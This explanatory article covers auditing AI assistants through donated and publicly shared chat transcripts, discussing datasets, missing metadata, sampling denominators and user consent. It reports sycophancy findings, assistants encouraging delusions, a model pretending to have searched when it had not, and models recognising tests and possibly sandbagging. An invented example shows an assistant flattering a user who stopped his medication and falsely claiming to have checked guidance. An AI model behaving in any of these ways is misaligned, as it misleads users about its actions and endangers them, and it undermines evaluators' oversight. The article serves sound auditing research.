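# Donated and Public Chat Transcripts as Evidence for Auditing AI Assistants

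## What does it mean to audit an AI assistant from real conversations?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions, draft text, write code and keep people company through conversation. Each is built on a large language model, a program that has learned from enormous amounts of text how to continue a conversation. Most of these conversations are private and the company that runs the assistant holds the records, so researchers cannot observe them as they observe posts on social media. Nicholas (2024) wrote in *Grounding AI Policy*, a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, that researchers have identified many harms assistants could cause but, because of this lack of access, have few ways to learn which ones they do cause.

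A behavioural audit compares what an assistant does with a stated standard. The auditors are usually outside the company that makes the assistant, and they can study conversations that some users give to researchers or put online. The word "audit" also has wider senses. *Auditing large language models* (2023) separates audits of a company's governance, of a model, and of the applications built on the model. Real conversations are mainly evidence about applications, which differ considerably from the models they are built on.

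### The model and the product around it

A deployed assistant is the product people use, which combines a language model with a system prompt, memory, tools, filters and an interface. When someone sends a message, the company's software first selects which version of the model will answer. It then puts the system prompt, which contains company instructions usually hidden from the user, before the conversation. It may also add memory, which is information the assistant saved about the user in earlier conversations. The model then writes a reply, sometimes after using a tool such as web search. Filters may block or change the reply before the user sees it.

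| Layer | What it does | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | Accepts the message and displays the reply | Everything on the screen, with an ordinary account |
| Routing | Chooses the model version that answers | At most a product name in a menu |
| System prompt | Instructs the model before the user's first message | Usually nothing official; copies circulate, some of them old or incomplete |
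| Memory | Carries information between conversations | The on/off setting and often a summary, but not the underlying records |
| Model and its settings | Produces the text | The behaviour of a named version through developer access, with no proof that the product runs the same one |
| Tools | Search the web, run code, open files | Traces such as citations, where the interface displays them |
| Filters | Block or alter messages and replies | Only effects, which can look like the model's own refusals |

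The table simplifies a nine-layer scheme from *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) by Wang, Baumann and colleagues, who also measured how much the surrounding layers matter. They sent identical questions to seven chat products and to the matching models through the API, which developers use to send text to a model from their own software. Answers through the API scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average. The gap was much wider on a test of sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user beyond what the facts support. In each pair of prompts, a person describes a quarrel and asks who was in the wrong, then a second version reverses the moral roles. A model that sides with the writer both times is agreeing with whoever asks. Claude Haiku 4.5 sided with the writer both times in 27% of pairs through the API and 56% through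 the chat product. Across all seven products the share rose from 21% to 33%, although it fell slightly for GPT 5.3 Instant.

Wang and colleagues could not confirm that both channels served exactly the same model version, so part of the gap may come from a difference in models. Adding publicly circulating system prompts to the API requests hardly narrowed the difference in accuracy. Either way, auditors can't assume that results from the API apply to the other channel.

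A real conversation contains the joint output of every layer of the assistant, as the user met it, but seldom enough information to tell which layer was responsible. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), a study of companion chatbots, started with 553 conversations donated by users of Replika and Character.AI, and kept 145 after removing very short ones and roleplay unconnected with the user's real identity. The files didn't include the chatbots' configurations, so the Character.AI estimates had to average over whatever personas users had created. Claims about memory are harder to check. If an assistant says it will remember a user's allergy, the transcript records the promise, but checking whether the software stored anything requires the company's records. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026) sets out a procedure for checking such self-descriptions, with "unresolved" as one permitted verdict.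 It requires both the logs of what the system wrote to memory and the system's source code, which operators have but users do not.

### Reading a transcript

A transcript is the record of a conversation between a user and an assistant, with any saved metadata, such as dates, model version and citations. In an invented example, a man writes that he stopped taking his blood-pressure tablets because he felt well last week, and he asks whether that was reasonable. The assistant replies that he clearly knows his own body, that it has checked current guidance, and that a short break is usually harmless. He mentions that his sister, a nurse, was annoyed with him, and the assistant answers that nurses tend to be cautious. Two messages later he mentions a headache and blurred vision, and the assistant urges him to call a doctor at once.

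An auditor needs a standard before judging this conversation, such as that an assistant should not endorse stopping prescribed medicine without sending the user back to whoever prescribed it. The first reply fails that standard. The compliment about knowing his own body and the dismissal of the sister could both be labeled sycophancy. The statement about checking guidance is instead a factual claim about what the software did, so the auditor would look for a record of a search. If the transcript preserved only the text, the auditor can't tell whether a search took place. The advice to call a doctor is correct but comes late in the conversation.

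Some of what matters is not in the transcript. The man's doctor might have told him to stop, and he might have said so last month in a conversation that the assistant's memory carried forward. He might be a student trying the assistant out. Nicholas points out that a request for an email chasing an unpaid bill could come from a fraudster or from someone dreading an awkward conversation, and the chat log would be the same in both cases.

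The usual alternative to auditing from real conversations is a controlled evaluation, in which the evaluator writes or simulates the user's side. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026), researchers wrote 30 profiles of vulnerable users and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play each of them in conversations of up to ten exchanges with each of nine models. Three runs of every combination produced 810 conversations. Because the profiles stayed fixed, differences between models could not come from differences between users, a control that real transcripts don't offer. But none of the simulated users was a real patient, and the researchers accessed the models through an API service.

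Some audits use an intermediate design, simulating the user but testing the real product. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) had research assistants paste messages from a language model playing a delusional or conspiracy-minded person into the ChatGPT website, twenty turns at a time, and compared the replies with those from the API. With GPT-4o, the API version showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour as the website. With GPT-5, the website did somewhat worse. A researcher therefore could not have corrected the API results by assuming that they always err in the same direction.

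### Whether, how and how often

Auditors may want to know whether a behaviour occurs, how it unfolds, or how often it happens. These questions require different evidence, and much confusion about chat transcripts comes from using evidence suited to one question to answer another.

One transcript can establish that a behaviour occurs if it is genuine and runs from the start of the conversation, since the user may have asked the assistant to play a reckless character. It should also identify the product and the date. A later failure to reproduce the reply is only weak evidence against the transcript, because a model's output varies by chance and companies change their products without notice. Kirgis and colleagues compared August and October results from the same GPT-5 API endpoint. Harmful behaviours outnumbered protective ones by roughly ten to one in August, but protective behaviours outnumbered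 harmful ones by a similar margin in October. A transcript in which nothing goes wrong also does not show that the assistant always behaves well.

To learn how a behaviour unfolds, an auditor needs the whole conversation in order. A simple tally of the invented exchange would record one referral to a doctor, even if the referral had come in the first reply, before the symptoms came up. Kirgis and colleagues found a similar difference in timing in their tests on the ChatGPT website. GPT-4o and GPT-5 pointed the user towards outside help at similar overall rates, but GPT-4o did so most around the fourth turn and then less and less, while GPT-5 did so more and more, peaking near the end. GPT-5's pattern is clearly better for someone sinking deeper into a delusion over an evening. One complete transcript is enough to describe how one conversation went, but calling that course typical is a claim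 about frequency.

To work out how often an incident happens, an auditor needs a denominator, the total number of conversations or users. Fifty alarming transcripts might come from a thousand conversations or from a billion. The choice of unit also matters, because a behavior that is rare per turn can be much more common per user. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reports a behavior it calls calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had run a search. The measured rate in ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.4 was 35.2 per 100,000 turns. At that rate, a person who received 2,000 replies from the model would have about an even chance of encountering the behavior at least once, if each reply were an independent draw.

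An auditor can also use the denominator to judge how much weight to give a sample in which a behaviour never appears. If a behaviour occurs in a proportion p of replies, the chance of seeing it at least once in n randomly chosen replies is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) use this formula to show that a behaviour with a true rate of 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a sample of 100,000 conversations. A sample of that size can easily miss much rarer behaviours. The formula assumes random sampling, which donated and posted transcripts do not provide.

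Policy decisions often depend on how frequently something happens in real use. After researchers found chatbots giving wrong information about US elections, Google stopped Gemini from answering any election questions. Nicholas points out that outsiders couldn't tell whether the misinformation this prevented outweighed the useful answers it blocked, because they didn't know how many people were asking.

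### Why outsiders look beyond the companies' own findings

Outsiders have three main sources of real conversations. In a data donation, a user chooses to give researchers their own chat history. A public chat-log corpus is a public dataset of conversations, such as WildChat. Posted transcripts are conversations that users publish themselves, often through a share link, a web address the assistant creates for showing one conversation to others. Insiders have the company's logs, its records of conversations on its own product.

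Only developers' logs come close to covering every conversation, and Sheahan and Carroll, writing for OpenAI, accept that the most informative evidence is often available only to developers. Companies publish some of what they find in these logs, but they choose the subject, the categories and when to publish. Outside evaluators, as Kirgis and colleagues note, have to take the results at face value. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers' disclosures each year, lists the use and impact of models after release among the areas where companies are most opaque. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 to 40 in a year, but the index had added indicators and companies, so the drop overstates any change in conduct.

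Four anonymous sources told Wired that OpenAI had grown hesitant to publish research on AI's negative economic effects, according to a report quoted in beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. OpenAI replied that it had only broadened the team's scope. The dispute concerned economics, not chat logs, and does not prove that any company has buried a finding about its assistant's behaviour. Still, when a company publishes nothing about a behaviour, outsiders cannot tell whether it looked and found nothing, looked and withheld what it found, or never looked.

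### When the test does not resemble the use

Many outsiders run controlled evaluations instead of using chat logs. Williams and colleagues list three weaknesses of standard evaluations. The tests cover too few of the ways people use an assistant. Their prompts are often chosen because they are likely to cause failures, which suits a stress test but not an estimate of how often failures occur. And models can often recognise the tests. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, adds that some failures appear only under the full range of real use, so nobody has thought to test for them.

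Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark by researchers at LASR Labs and the UK AI Security Institute, measures only this ability, not a model's tendency to wonder unprompted whether it is being tested and act on its conclusion. A model that does act on it can distort results by behaving well because it is being tested, or badly because it infers that nothing in a simulation has consequences. It may also deliberately underperform on a test of skill.

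Li and colleagues showed twelve models a mixture of test transcripts and real ones and asked which were which. They scored each model by the probability that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The scores ran from 0.76 to 0.89. Williams and colleagues found a clearer separation using OpenAI's own data. GPT-5.2 classified between 98.9% and 100% of transcripts from standard tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. Format clues, such as exam-style questions and requests to produce a file called solution.py, explain much of this.

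Whether a model mentions that it might be in a test is a poor guide to whether it recognises the test. In the same study, GPT-5.2's written reasoning referred to being tested in 26.8% of runs on tests for scheming (the covert pursuit of its own aims) and in 1.2% of runs on tests for gaming the scoring, but when asked directly, the model recognised almost all of those runs as tests. The developers of a model called Beam also compare how often it makes such remarks in safety tests and in real traffic, but *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) cautions that a model's silence is not evidence that it is unaware of being tested.

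Real conversations largely avoid this problem on the model's side, though the 5.38% is a reminder that some ordinary uses look like tests, such as setting the assistant puzzles or pasting in homework. A version of the problem remains on the human side. Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) observe in *SHARECHAT* that people may write differently when they know researchers will read their messages. Conversations that people decide to share only afterwards are free of that influence, but researchers see only the ones people chose to share.

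## Where do the transcripts come from, and what does each kind record?

What a transcript records depends largely on how researchers obtained it. Researchers who run their own chat service know which model answered, but they see only what people did on that service. Those who collect share links get replies from the real product, but usually only one conversation per person. A donor who exports their ChatGPT history can provide years of conversations, but only those with ChatGPT.

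### Free access in exchange for logs

For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered people free use of OpenAI's models in return for permission to record and release their conversations. The team put two chatbots on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets. One used GPT-3.5 Turbo and the other GPT-4, both through OpenAI's API. Visitors needed no account, but they had to accept a data agreement and then confirm again before the chat window opened. The service stored the text of the conversations, each visitor's IP address and the request headers, which include details such as the browser's version and preferred languages.

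The service logged single turns, so the team reassembled the conversations. Each request contained the whole exchange up to that point, so they could match one turn to the next, and they also used IP addresses and headers. They rebuilt 1,054,528 conversations from about 2.7 million turns, held back 14,743 for a benchmark and released the other 1,039,785. These run from April 2023 to the end of April 2024 and cover 68 languages. English accounts for 53% of turns, Chinese for 13% and Russian for 12%.

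About three quarters of the conversations used GPT-3.5. The GPT-4 chatbot had no traffic from July to October 2023 because the team had suspended it to save money. An auditor who plotted average behaviour by month would therefore see shifts caused by the suspension, not by any change in the models.

The team kept the service running, and the later *WildChat-4.8M-Full* holds 4,743,336 conversations. It includes 122,921 conversations with o1-preview and o1-mini, models that reason through a problem before answering. Researchers must apply for access to this version, and the maintainers reject vague reasons such as "for research purposes". They recommend *WildChat-4.8M* for most uses, but it leaves out 1,543,476 conversations that automatic filters flagged as toxic. Anyone using the recommended version to audit harmful replies would miss about a third of the full corpus, probably the part most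 relevant to the audit.

*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains a million conversations with 25 models. They came from a demonstration site for the open model Vicuna and from Chatbot Arena, a site where people can try many companies' models. According to the dataset card, they were collected between April and August 2023 from about 210,000 IP addresses. Zhao and colleagues count 65 languages in the dataset and an average of two turns per conversation, with 78% of turns in English.

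Both corpora identify the model that answered, unlike many other transcripts, but neither records an assistant as its maker deploys it. Ai2, the research institute that hosts WildChat, says in its FAQ that GPT-4 sometimes identifies itself as GPT-3 in the WildChat logs, although it gave its version correctly on the ChatGPT website, perhaps because a system prompt specified it. An auditor who relied on WildChat could wrongly conclude that ChatGPT misleads its users about which model they are using.

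### Share links collected from the web

Before assistants had their own share buttons, some people published their ChatGPT conversations with a browser extension called ShareGPT. They had to click a button to share each conversation. According to *The ShareLM Collection and Plugin* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024), ShareGPT gathered more than 400,000 conversations, and about 90,000 of them became a public dataset before the service closed its API. The public dataset covers 41 languages by Zhao and colleagues' count, but 92% of its turns are in English.

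Yan and colleagues built ShareChat from the share links that assistants now create themselves. Shared pages from the same assistant, such as ChatGPT, have addresses that begin the same way, so the team searched for these patterns in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. An automated browser then opened each link, expanded hidden parts such as Claude's reasoning, and saved the page as structured data. ShareChat contains 142,808 conversations in 101 languages, dated April 2023 to October 2025, with an average of 4.6 turns each.

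ShareChat covers five assistants very unevenly. ChatGPT supplies 102,740 conversations, Perplexity 17,305, Grok 14,415, Gemini 7,402 and Claude only 946. What the team could extract also depended on how each company had designed its share page:

| Assistant | Model version | Time of each turn | Citations | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Grok | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
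| Gemini | Yes | No | No | No |
| Perplexity | No | No | Yes | No |
| Claude | No | No | No | Yes |

An auditor could trace a false claim by Grok to a particular model version and check the sources it cited. The auditor could read the displayed reasoning in a Claude conversation but could not tell which release produced it.

The newest large collection is *sharetrawl*, which extends ShareChat and adds conversations every week. On 9 September 2026 it held 244,484 conversations from nine assistants, and 31% of the links came from ShareChat's list. Its maintainers search more widely than Yan and colleagues did, looking through web archives, security scans of websites, code repositories, public WeChat articles and forums such as Reddit and Hacker News. They then open each link in a real browser. They approve access by hand and only for non-commercial research.

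The maintainers often record where they found a link. This helps an auditor because someone who posts a conversation on Reddit to complain about it has a different reason for sharing than a programmer who saves one with some code. The sources they search also affect which assistants appear. Grok conversations make up a third of sharetrawl and a tenth of ShareChat, and the maintainers attribute the mix to what they can find rather than to how much people use each product. If Grok behaves differently from the others, comparing the two corpora's overall rates of a behavior would show a change even if no assistant had changed.

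The card assigns 104,778 conversations to 2026, using the date of the conversation or the date of collection, whichever is earlier. If a share page gives no date, only the collection date is available, so some conversations counted under 2026 may be older.

### Donated histories

OpenAI lets users download their entire ChatGPT history, and most donation studies rely on this. For *Reported vs. Logged ChatGPT Use*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Voncken (2025) instructed donors to open the settings, choose "Data Controls" and request an export. An email with a download link arrives within minutes. Donors then had to unzip the folder and upload only the file called conversation.json through the study's form.

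Some researchers base the same request on European law. Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people obtain the personal data that a company processes about them. In *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) asked 300 people to use this right and donate the result. They paid $5 for the conversations and smaller sums for a survey and optional files. They recruited through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research, and accepted only users with at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days. Half of the donors lived in the United States, where people generally do not have this right, so the study probably depended on OpenAI offering its download to everyone. The legal right would matter more for an assistant that offers no such download.

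The download's conversation file has the text of every message, with its time and the model used. Other files list the conversations the user has shared and the replies they have rated, and the download also includes documents and images. Karnam and colleagues did not collect the file that holds the user's name, email address and phone number. Their dataset, InVivoGPT, covers 138,231 conversations and 825,672 turns from December 2022 to January 2026.

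Karnam and colleagues compared their data with the enlarged WildChat. Nearly 95% of WildChat's 2.6 million users appear in a single conversation, although some may be the same people returning from a new IP address. Only 837 users met the activity threshold for InVivoGPT. The researchers sampled 300 of these at random. The sampled users averaged 2.6 turns per conversation and were active for 333 days on average, compared with 6.0 turns and 714 days for the donors. WildChat therefore offers little evidence of how an assistant treats someone over a year or two.

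For the largest of these donations, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (*How People Use ChatGPT*, 2026) recruited 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan through Clickworker, a site for paid online tasks. The donors gave 202,590 conversations dating from December 2022 to February 2026, and stated their age and gender. A script on each donor's computer removed names and contact details before the upload. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) uses the same panel to audit medical answers.

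Researchers can also ask donors for information that no transcript contains. For *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories*, Sehgal, Folk and colleagues (2026) had 766 donors complete a questionnaire about recent symptoms of depression. They could then compare how ChatGPT answered people with more and less severe symptoms, whether or not those people had mentioned their symptoms in the chat.

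Even a full export records only part of a person's AI use. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that 76.5% of its 408 ChatGPT donors also used another chatbot more than once a month, but the team did not collect those histories. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella chose ChatGPT because its export made a multi-year study possible. They note that their data exclude people who use AI mainly through WhatsApp, a search engine or Gemini.

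Researchers sometimes discard fields that an auditor would need. To store as little personal data as possible, Voncken kept only the text, the times and a few identifiers from each export, and dropped the name of the model. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025), based on exports from 36 American undergraduates who received $10 each, describes a cleaned file that also has no model field. Neither study was an audit or needed the model's name. But an auditor who reused the cleaned data could not link a bad answer to a model release, even if the original export had made that possible.

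### Browser extensions

A browser extension can collect conversations from assistants that offer no export. ShareLM, by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, is a Chrome extension that works on ChatGPT and two common interfaces for open models. It reads messages from the page during the conversation and stores them on the user's computer. A banner shows that it is recording and has a pause button. After 24 hours, the extension sends the conversations to the researchers' server unless the user has deleted them. A random ID links each user's conversations, and the extension infers which model replied from the page's URL.

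The ShareLM collection contains more than 2.3 million conversations with over 40 models. Most of them come from existing datasets, including WildChat and conversations from Chatbot Arena, which the team merged with the recordings from its own extension. Someone who finds the same fault in WildChat and in the ShareLM collection may therefore have found the same conversations twice.

For *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected chats from Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters. Donors used a Chrome extension to download their chats as files and chose which ones to submit. The 237 donors gave 4,664 sessions with 464,687 messages, about 100 per session. The study period ended in January 2025. Because donors chose what to submit, the files cannot show what share of anyone's conversations went badly.

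The Chrome Web Store lists a *Chatbot Data Donation Tool* whose contact address belongs to the first author of that study. It was last updated in November 2025 and has 16 users, which counts current installations, not everyone who has ever donated with it.

### Logs from people who report harm

Researchers who study rare and serious harm can look for the people affected. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) ran an online survey from September 2025 to January 2026 in which people could describe a harmful experience with a chatbot and upload their logs. They also received logs from the Human Line Project, a non-profit community for people who have suffered emotional harm from AI. With its members' consent, the project had identifying details removed before the researchers saw the text.

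The researchers had usable logs from 19 people, containing 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. They excluded logs that were not in English, were hard to process (such as image files), or showed no sign of delusions. The files came in whatever form people had kept them. The team could not determine which model had replied to nine of the participants. Age or gender is known for only four people, because every survey question was optional and the support group passed on no demographic details.

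The same researchers still invite people to share such experiences through SPIRALS, a Stanford recruitment site where uploading a transcript is optional. Nobody knows how many people saw these invitations, or how many had a harmful experience and didn't share it. So the collection can't show how common such conversations are, though it can show in detail how they develop.

### A standing panel of web users

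The studies above recruit donors for one project at a time, but the National Internet Observatory maintains a panel of Americans whose web-use data many researchers can share. About 10,000 people have installed its browser extension since November 2022, and 2,000 to 3,000 are currently active.

So far the Observatory offers little for an audit of chat assistants. One dataset records which pages people visited and for how long. Another contains Google and Bing searches with their results, including AI summaries, so an auditor could check the summaries people received for real searches. The Observatory has announced a future release of data on generative AI use. Only academic researchers can get access, and they must complete ethics training and have their institution sign an agreement. They analyse the data on a secure system at Northeastern University and cannot take a copy away.

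### How many people donate when asked

Few studies report how many people they asked. The three that do give similar figures, if one counts only people who had already started a study:

| Study | People who could have donated | Donors | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues | 2,884 eligible weekly ChatGPT users | 767 | 27% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 1,131 people who completed the survey | 237 | 21% |
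| Voncken | 80 people who completed the survey | 24 | 30% |

Each percentage depends on the group it is calculated from. Zhang and colleagues' share falls to 17% if the total includes all 1,417 eligible people, some of whom never finished the survey. Voncken estimates that the Instagram announcements reached about 2,000 people, and about 1% of that number uploaded a file.

Zhang and colleagues offered $20 for the chats and Voncken offered a place in a voucher lottery, yet Voncken received chats from a larger share of participants. The groups and requests differed too much for this to show that money makes no difference. Zhang's participants, who used Character.AI, had to install software and hand over conversations that were often intimate.

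In Voncken's counts, 29 of the 80 people who completed the survey never opened the donation page, and another 27 opened it but uploaded nothing. Some of them may have decided against it once they saw what the file would contain, and others may have given up on the export, but the counts don't show how many did either.

People who have donated once seem more willing to donate again. When Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues asked their 767 donors for a different file, the record of their work on Prolific, 425 (55%) agreed. Those who agreed had used ChatGPT about as often as those who did not. This is reassuring only about the second request, because the comparison excludes the roughly 2,100 eligible people who did not donate the first time.

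### What each record leaves out

The table compares the main sources. "Not described" means the studies do not mention such a field, though the raw files may contain one.

| Source | Model version | System prompt | Memory | Reasoning traces | Citations | Links one person's sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | Exact API version | Not the product's | Not the product's | No | No | Partly, by scrambled IP address |
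| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Model name | Not the product's | Not the product's | No | No | No |
| ShareGPT | Product only | No | No | No | No | No |
| ShareChat | ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini | No | No | Grok, Claude | Grok, Perplexity | No |
| sharetrawl | Where the platform discloses it | No | No | Where displayed | No separate field | No |
| ChatGPT export | Yes | No | Updates only | Not described | Not described | Yes |
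| ShareLM extension | Inferred from the web address | No | No | Not described | Not described | Yes, by random ID |
| Character.AI extension | Not described | No | No | Not described | Not described | Only the sessions chosen |
| Logs from people reporting harm | Unknown for 9 of 19 people | No | No | Depends on the file | Depends on the file | Yes |

Without the model version, an auditor cannot tell which release was at fault. If an assistant encouraged someone's delusion, the company may reply that it has since replaced the model, and nobody outside the company can check whether the old model or the current one was responsible. Asking the assistant which model it is isn't reliable, since GPT-4 made mistakes about its own name in WildChat. The date also matters, as the two rounds of GPT-5 tests by Kirgis and colleagues showed.

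The system prompt is missing from every source that records a real product. Suppose an assistant refuses to discuss a political candidate. If the refusal comes from an instruction in the system prompt, the company could delete that instruction in minutes, but a refusal learned in training usually takes more training to change. Without the prompt, an auditor cannot tell which remedy to ask for.

As the blood-pressure example showed, judging a reply can require knowing what the assistant had stored earlier. ChatGPT exports preserve some of this information. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) examined the exports of 80 InVivoGPT donors, which showed when ChatGPT had updated its memory, sometimes at the user's request and sometimes without one. But the export contents that Karnam and colleagues list don't include which memories the software supplied to the model for a particular reply, so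 an auditor rerunning the conversation could not fully recreate the model's input.

Reasoning traces are the working that some assistants display before an answer. If an assistant recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine, the trace may show whether it misread the question or noticed the danger and answered anyway. A trace is an incomplete account of how the model reached its answer, so an auditor can use it as a clue but not as proof.

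Lost citations can make an assistant look worse than it was. In ShareChat, 57% of Grok conversations and 49% of Perplexity conversations include sources. The ChatGPT conversations include none because the team could not extract them, though users may have seen links. An auditor counting unsupported claims would therefore wrongly include some that had a source. Lost citations can also make an assistant look better than it was, because a claim that seems well supported may have cited a page that does not back it up, and nobody can check that without the link.

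When a collection does not link one person's sessions, an auditor cannot see gradual changes or tell whether fifty bad replies went to fifty people or to one. Sehgal, Folk and colleagues point out that someone who returns month after month with the same distress can look ordinary in any single exchange, and that the pattern appears only across the whole history.

### How far the collections lag behind current assistants

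Companies replace their models several times a year, so a corpus can be out of date before anyone publishes an analysis of it. The sharetrawl card gives the usual delay for public datasets as six to twelve months. Its own dates suggest this is optimistic, since WildChat's latest conversations were already about 14 months old when the card was updated in September 2026.

| Collection | Latest conversations | Age in December 2026 |
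|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | August 2023 | More than 3 years |
| ShareGPT | Inactive by 2024 | About 2 years or more |
| WildChat, first release | April 2024 | 2 years and 7 months |
| Character.AI donations | January 2025 | Almost 2 years |
| WildChat, enlarged | July 2025 | About 16 months |
| ShareChat | October 2025 | About 13 months |
| InVivoGPT | January 2026 | About 10 months |
| Logs from people reporting harm | January 2026 at the latest | At least 10 months |
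| Four-country donations | February 2026 | About 9 months |
| sharetrawl | September 2026, updated weekly | 3 months or less |

The ShareLM collection is not in the table because it combines datasets of many ages. For the others, the latest date can make the collection seem newer than it is, because most of the conversations are older. Moore and colleagues were still collecting logs for their study in January 2026, but 81% of the chats were with GPT-4o and only 12% with GPT-5.

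An old corpus can show how a particular model treated people, which may be what a court or regulator wants to know, but it is weak evidence about the product people use today. Donated transcripts could be much more recent, because an export runs up to the day the user requests it. However, finding donors takes time. Karnam and colleagues needed from July 2025 to January 2026 to collect 300 histories.

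## Who has agreed to this use of their conversations?

A person can validly consent to research on their conversations only if they know what they are sharing, who will receive it and what the recipients will do with it. They must also be able to change their mind later. Europe's GDPR similarly defines consent as freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and requires that withdrawing it be as easy as giving it. None of the main sources of transcripts meets all these conditions.

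### Asking before collecting

WildChat's users had to consent twice before they could chat. Zhao and colleagues titled the first screen "User Consent for Data Collection, Use, and Sharing", so anyone who read it knew that the team was collecting their conversations to share them. Users could hardly have known what later researchers would study.

Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (*AI Fiction in the Wild*, 2026) searched more than 500,000 English conversations from WildChat and found that over a third involved generating fiction, often fan fiction or erotica. They show how one person kept revising the same time-travel story, print several of the prompts with dates and times, and liken this kind of reading to using pornography. They also released the fiction conversations as a separate dataset, with a website where the public can browse them. All of this fits an agreement to public release, but the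 person with the time-travel story had agreed to unknown future uses, which is weaker than agreeing to this one.

The ShareLM extension has the same open-ended purpose. In its consent text, Don-Yehiya and colleagues tell users that their chats will enter an openly licensed dataset for developers and researchers, and that the content might identify them.

People who donate an exported history usually give it to one team for a stated study, so they know more about the recipient and the purpose, but they may know less about what they are sharing. InVivoGPT's donors gave about 460 conversations each on average, some of them years old, and few people could say what all of those contain. The Character.AI donors picked individual chats, so they had a better idea of what they were sharing, but the record they left is incomplete. Auditors therefore have to trade some donor awareness for more complete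 records, or the reverse.

### What European law gives a donor

The GDPR gives users two rights that help them obtain their histories. Karnam and colleagues asked their donors to use the right of access, under which a company normally has a month to respond. The right to data portability, in Article 20, lets users receive their data in a structured, machine-readable format and pass it to someone else. They can also have the company send it directly where that is technically feasible.

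The right to data portability covers only data that the user "provided". That clearly includes the prompts, but it may not include the replies, which the company's software generated and which an audit can't do without. The right of access is broader and can cover replies that contain information about the user, but it doesn't guarantee a format that researchers can easily process. Neither right would normally cover a standard system prompt, because it isn't information about the user. Both rights are also limited where a copy would harm other people's rights, and the law doesn't specify how that limit applies to a chat full of other people's names.

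Even if a user has the right to pass on a file, the researcher needs a separate legal basis for using it. For chats that reveal someone's health, religion or sex life, that usually means explicit consent or a specific legal exemption for research.

### What people agree to when they share a link

Someone who creates a share link agrees to let others see a page. Yan and colleagues defend using these pages in ShareChat by noting that users "voluntarily generated" the links and that the team did not bypass any login. An ethics board approved the collection, the team removed identifying details, and the licence forbids attempts to restore them. These measures reduce the risk to users, but they do not mean that users agreed to have their conversations included in a dataset.

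Events in 2025 showed how poorly users understood even shared pages. In August, researchers discovered that Google was indexing shared ChatGPT conversations, so strangers could find them through an ordinary search. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu et al., 2025) reports that the pages exposed passport numbers, medical records and employment histories, and that users had shared them inadvertently. OpenAI had offered a tick-box that let search engines find a shared page, and it withdrew the option that summer. Some of these users had therefore formally opted in, but a collector who sees only the shared page can't tell what they thought they were accepting.

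Copies of shared conversations also survived in web archives. In November 2025 the Washington Post published an analysis of ChatGPT conversations from the Internet Archive. Its reporters downloaded 93,268 conversations, using a list compiled by the online researcher Henk van Ess, and analysed the 47,000 that dated from June 2024 or later and were mainly in English. People sorted a random sample of 500 by topic, and language models sorted a sample of 2,000 that included those 500. The Post gave a margin of error of 4.36 percentage points for the smaller sample, which covers how well the 500 represent the archived conversations but not the larger uncertainty about how well the archived conversations represent ChatGPT's use.

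ChatGPT began its replies with "yes", "correct" or something similar nearly 17,500 times, almost ten times as often as it began with "no" or "wrong". The Post took this as a sign that ChatGPT cheers users on, and also described conversations in which ChatGPT encouraged far-fetched conspiracy theories. Those conversations are better evidence of sycophancy than the count, which doesn't measure how often "yes" was the right answer.

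The reporters also found more than 550 email addresses and 76 phone numbers. In one conversation, a man asked for help with a letter to persuade his ex-wife to let him see their children, and he included names and locations. He may have meant to show the draft to a friend.

### Which uses people find acceptable

Tran and colleagues asked 300 American adults who use ChatGPT to judge 30 short scenarios each, which produced 9,000 judgments. In every scenario, someone had shared the participant's own ChatGPT conversations. The researchers randomly varied seven details: the recipient, the recipient's location, the purpose, the type of conversation, what the user had been told or asked, whether the conversations were anonymous, and whether software had removed identifying details. Participants rated on a 100-point scale how strongly they agreed that the use was appropriate and that it would concern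 them.

The average was 37.6 for appropriateness and 67.3 for concern, so people mostly disapproved. The table gives the estimated effect, in points, of weakening each safeguard.

| Change in the scenario | Appropriateness | Concern |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody informed the user, instead of asking for consent first | −4.2 | +2.4 |
| Someone informed the user but did not ask | −0.4 (not significant) | +0.2 (not significant) |
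| Identifying details left in | −2.0 | +2.3 |
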